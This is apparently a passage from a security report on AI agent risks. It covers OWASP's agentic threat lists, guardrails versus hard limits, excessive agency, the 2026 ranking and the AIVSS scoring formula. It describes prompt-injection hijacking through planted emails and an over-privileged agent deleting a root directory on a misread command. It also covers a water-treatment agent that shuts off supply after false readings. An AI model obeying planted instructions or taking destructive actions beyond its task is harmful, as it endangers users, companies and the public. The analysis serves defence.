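Underkoffler's defence against ASI01 pairs runtime analysis of an agent's intent with guardrails that block actions outside its authorised task. Bargury is less confident in guardrails. In a post on the Zenity Labs site, *Why Aren't We Making Any Progress In Security From AI*, he calls them "soft boundaries" and insists that hard ones exist.

A soft boundary relies on a model's judgment. It might be an instruction telling the agent to ignore suspicious requests, or a second model that looks for signs of manipulation. It can stop many attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until it gets through. A hard boundary is a limit that ordinary software enforces whatever the model produces. If an assistant that summarises email has no way to send data outside the company, a planted message can't make it do so.

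OWASP's guide includes both kinds. For T6, it suggests having another model check the agent and flag large departures from its goal. For tool misuse, it suggests running tools in an isolated environment and destroying it after each use. It also recommends granting access to a tool only when needed and revoking that access straight afterwards.

The second model may have the same weakness as the first if it reads the same email, but it can sometimes check the proposed action against the user's request without reading the email. For example, someone who asked for a summary probably didn't want old attachments sent to a stranger. This check becomes much harder if the agent's job is to answer customers and send them documents, because the attack may look like ordinary work.

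Hard boundaries also have a drawback, since they block useful actions such as replying to email. Most companies will want some agents to do risky things, so they will need guardrails for whatever the boundaries still allow. Underkoffler's advice is therefore reasonable as one layer of defence, but a poor choice as the main one.

OWASP's advice on ASI01 is broader than the advice in Underkoffler's post. According to Hughes, OWASP recommends treating all natural-language input as untrusted, giving agents and their tools as few privileges as possible, and checking intent before high-impact actions. Under ASI01, Underkoffler mentions only monitoring and guardrails. The post does call for limited privileges under ASI03 and isolation under ASI05, so the company doesn't dismiss hard limits, but someone who read only the hijacking entry would miss the measures that still work when a guardrail fails.

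## Excessive agency: definition, ranking, scoring and restraint

When a guardrail fails, the harm depends on what the agent can do. OWASP's LLM Top 10 includes "excessive agency", which means that an AI system can do more than its task needs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* lists OWASP's main causes as excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy. An attacker, an ambiguous request or a mistake by the model may trigger the damage.

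### A mail assistant that can do too much

Suppose a company wants an assistant that summarises incoming email. The developer connects it to the mailbox with a ready-made tool that can read, send and delete messages. The tool's login has full access, and the assistant acts without anyone's approval.

| Cause | In the mail assistant | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | The tool can send and delete as well as read | A tool that can only read |
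| Too many permissions | The login allows sending and deleting | A login with read-only access |
| Too much autonomy | The assistant sends messages without asking | A person approves each message before it goes |

Removing the send function may not be enough if the login keeps the same permissions, because another tool that uses the login, or code the agent writes, could still send mail. A read-only login is probably the best single fix, because the mail server then rejects requests to send mail wherever they come from.

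If the company later wants the assistant to also answer messages, the assistant will need both the function and the permission to send them. The only remaining fix is to limit its autonomy by having a person approve each reply. Approval is the weakest of the fixes, because someone who approves fifty replies a day will soon stop reading them.

### Who steers the agent, and how far it can go

An agent is hijacked when an attacker steers it, and it has excessive agency when it can do more than it needs to. Either can occur alone. A planted email might get the read-only assistant to tell an employee that a supplier has changed its bank details. The attacker has then hijacked an assistant that has no power it doesn't need. Excessive agency can also cause harm without an attacker. AIVSS, OWASP's scoring document for agents, describes a highly privileged agent that takes "clear cache" to mean deleting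 the root directory.

The 2026 LLM Top 10 treats limits on agency as a defence against hijacking. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP advises developers to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instructions, and to restrict what the model can do and what its outputs can reach. Bargury made the same argument in OWASP's September announcement, saying the work is "to contain what a fooled agent can reach before it acts". This is again the argument for hard boundaries, which is weakest for an agent that needs dangerous powers to do its job, such as one that pays invoices.

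### ASI02, ASI03 and least agency

The Agentic Top 10 has no entry called excessive agency. It splits most of the idea between ASI02 (tool misuse) and ASI03 (identity and privilege abuse). In TechRepublic's summary, excess privilege is one cause of ASI02, while ASI03 concerns access an agent has inherited.

The mail assistant's unnecessary send function belongs under ASI02. Its login, which grants too much access, could go under ASI02 or ASI03, but ASI03 fits better if the assistant took over the employee's logged-in session. OWASP warns in its threat guide that agents can pick up far more access than they need from a user's session or a service's token.

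The guide also explains that agents complicate the older idea because they can combine tools in ways nobody planned. An agent might fetch confidential data through a tool that permits this, then include the data in a reply to someone who shouldn't see it. Each tool enforced its rules correctly, so a developer who checks the tools one at a time won't find the problem.

Neither entry deals directly with autonomy. The Agentic Top 10 addresses it through the principle of least agency, which holds that an agent should get only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This goes further than least privilege, the older rule that an account should have only the access its work requires. For example, a customer service agent may need permission to issue refunds, but under least agency the company would still ask whether the agent should issue a £5,000 refund without a person's approval.

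Least agency is harder to check than least privilege. An administrator can look up an account's permissions, but no standard setting shows how much an agent decides for itself.

### The confused deputy

An agent with inherited access can become a confused deputy, much like a low-code application with an embedded identity. OWASP uses the term for an agent that has more privileges than its user and is tricked into misusing them. In its example, an agent can run database queries but doesn't properly check the user's input or credentials, so an attacker gets it to run a privileged query that the attacker couldn't run directly.

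Nobody has to trick the low-code application, though. Jane's colleagues used a connection they had been given. The application also performs only the operations its maker built. An agent chooses its own steps, so a persuasive request might lead it to do anything its credentials allow.

OWASP recommends giving the agent as few privileges as possible when it acts for a user, and checking that the user has the right to what they ask for. Jane's repair, which ran each query under the user's own identity, follows the same principle. It works well when the user asks for something they aren't allowed to have, because the agent then has no rights beyond the user's own.

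Limiting an agent to its user's privileges doesn't stop an attack through instructions planted in an email, because the agent then uses the employee's own rights on behalf of a stranger. Strictly speaking, OWASP's definition of excessive agency doesn't cover this case, because the agent has no more privileges than its user. But the mechanism is the same, because the agent has more privileges than the person who wrote the instructions.

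### The 2026 ranking

Excessive agency rose from sixth place in the 2025 LLM Top 10 to third in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) published in early August. Only prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure rank higher.

For this edition, the project added incident data to its usual vote by practitioners. ReversingLabs reports that the project collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, and that automated classifiers found 6,639 of them, about 86%, detailed enough to sort. According to Cyber Security News, the vote still counted for roughly 75% of the result. OWASP's announcement and download page confirm that incident data went into the list but give no weights, so the 75% figure relies on press coverage of the document.

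The weights don't fully explain the order either. Infosecurity Magazine reports that prompt injection came first with practitioners but wouldn't have made the top ten on raw incidents. If the project had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection would have scored at least 3.5 (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11). Sensitive information disclosure, where OWASP says the vote and the incidents correspond closely, would have scored about 2 and taken first place. The project must have combined something other than ranks, or adjusted the order by judgment at the end.

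OWASP defends prompt injection's high ranking by arguing that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This is plausible, but it can't be tested with the same incident records, and a similar argument could justify a high ranking for almost any risk that experts fear but that doesn't appear in the records.

Excessive agency could have risen in the ranking even if such incidents did not become more common. A rank only compares one risk with the others, so an entry can move up because others moved down. The basis for the ranking also changed, from judgment in 2025 to judgment and incidents in 2026. Most of the weight still went to the views of practitioners, who may have been thinking more about agents as their employers installed them.

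To show an increase, the project would need yearly counts of excessive agency incidents, classified the same way each year. Even then, the count could grow just because companies were running more agents. Dividing it by the number of agents in use would help, but nobody has a reliable figure for that.

Bargury claims more narrowly in the September announcement that excessive agency is where expert judgment and the incident record "agree most clearly". If so, the third place has better support than the first. Agreement between expert judgment and the incident record is still not evidence of a trend, and OWASP's similar remark about sensitive information disclosure suggests that excessive agency isn't the only entry with this kind of support.

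### Scoring an agent's reach: AIVSS

Security teams usually rate a software flaw from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). The score reflects how hard the flaw is to exploit and how much damage would follow. OWASP's AIVSS starts from the CVSS score and adds an "uplift" for the agent around the flaw. The idea is that a flaw that exposes a database does more harm if an agent can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

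The assessor rates the agent on ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. Two of them cover most of what the LLM Top 10 means by excessive agency:

| Rating | Autonomy | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A person is always in the loop | Read-only tools, or none |
| 0.5 | Acts alone only in non-critical or test settings | Some tools can make changes, within tight limits |
| 1 | Acts alone in production or critical systems | Broad, powerful tools, such as control of cloud systems or industrial equipment |

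The other factors include memory that lasts between sessions, the ability to switch identity, and contact with other agents. The formula is:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the ten ratings ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor ranges from 1 for weak or missing defences to 0.67 for strong ones.

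One of OWASP's examples is an agent that runs a city's water treatment. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds it false readings, and the agent shuts off the water supply. The calculation goes as follows:

1. The CVSS score is 6.9, which is Medium. The damage is severe, but the attacker needs a highly privileged machine on the local network.
2. The gap between 6.9 and 10 is 3.1.
3. The ten ratings add up to 7.5, including full marks for both autonomy and tools.
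4. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or about 2.26.
5. With no mitigation, the total is 9.16, which rounds to 9.2. That is Critical.

If the operator requires a person to approve every action and makes all the agent's tools read-only, the autonomy and tool ratings drop to 0, the sum falls to 5.5, and the score falls to 8.6. That is a small reduction for two changes that would stop the agent from shutting off the water by itself. The formula counts all ten factors equally, so autonomy and tools together supply at most a fifth of the possible uplift. A careful assessor would also lower the CVSS score because the possible damage has shrunk, but then most of the reduction would come from CVSS rather than the ten factors.

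OWASP's advice on using the scores is better than its method of calculating them. When the uplift from CVSS to AIVSS is larger than the original CVSS score, OWASP tells assessors to restrict the agent before patching the flaw. They can reduce its autonomy, take away tools, shorten its memory or add human oversight. In the example of an attacker who gradually shifts an assistant's goal, the CVSS score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1. That assistant has no relevant tools to take away, but removing its remaining autonomy, which OWASP rates at 0.5, would lower the AIVSS score to 6.7 and move it from High to Medium.

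The method also pushes most scores towards the top of the scale. CVSS rates three of OWASP's ten examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low. AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. OWASP chose the examples to illustrate serious risks, so scores for ordinary flaws may be more spread out. A team that got results like these would still have trouble deciding what to fix first, especially since OWASP tells users to treat all scores within a band as equivalent.

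The order of the risks is also odd. AIVSS ranks its ten core risks by severity as judged by experts, with tool misuse first and goal manipulation last, but the Agentic Top 10 puts goal hijack first, so a company that consulted both would get opposite advice about how much hijacking matters. OWASP says in the AIVSS document that the Agentic Top 10 derives from these core risks, while Sotiropoulos and colleagues present AIVSS as a separate effort that their list maps to.

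### How settled the scores are

AIVSS is still at version 0.8, which was released on 19 March 2026 and announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). Ken Huang leads the project with Bargury, Vineeth Sai Narajala, Bhavya Gupta and Tim Marple. The document also names Zenity's Underkoffler as leader of the low-code project, an AIVSS partner. The AIVSS review board consists mostly of people who buy or study security products, including security chiefs at Stanford and Harvard and two staff from NIST.

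OWASP calls the 0.67 limit on mitigation a "provisional anchor", which it set by consensus and expects to adjust as companies report results. It also warns users not to average scores, because the step from 5 to 6 may not represent the same increase in harm as the step from 9 to 10. Yet the formula itself adds and multiplies ratings whose steps may also be unequal.

The best available test of whether different people reach the same score is in *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of Google's protocol for AI agents that make payments. After one rater had scored the threats, eight others from universities and industry each rated 15 threats from a sample of 25. They filled in the CVSS measures and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the scores. These fell in the same severity band as the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases (92.5%).

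This is encouraging, but some of the agreement was easy to reach because the bands are wide and most of the threats in the study fell below High. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.52 to 0.98, so the true level of agreement could be quite modest. Agreement also doesn't show that a score is right, since eight people can apply a poor formula consistently.

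More importantly, Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5, which averaged the CVSS score with the sum of the ten ratings, so a cautious design could lower the score. In one of their cases, an attacker reuses a payment authorisation that the customer has already signed. The CVSS score is 8.9 and the ratings add up to 4, which gave 6.3, or Medium. With the same numbers, the version 0.8 formula gives 9.3, or Critical. The factors changed slightly between versions, so a new assessment might produce a different sum, but no sum could bring the version 0.8 score below 8.9 without credit for mitigation. Companies can therefore learn little from the agreement result about the version they would use now.

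### The Agent Control Standard

The Agent Control Standard is an open specification for inspecting agents and limiting what they do as they run. Bargury co-created it, and he and Lambros were coordinating the work when the Agent Control Standard project launched it in May 2026 and promised that no single company would own or control it. In September, OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to the GenAI Security Project. It is still at an early stage. At launch, contributors were working on how companies should verify an agent's identity and on support for coding agents. The security company WitnessAI welcomed the standard in the September announcement, but neither the launch notice nor OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page names a company that has adopted it.
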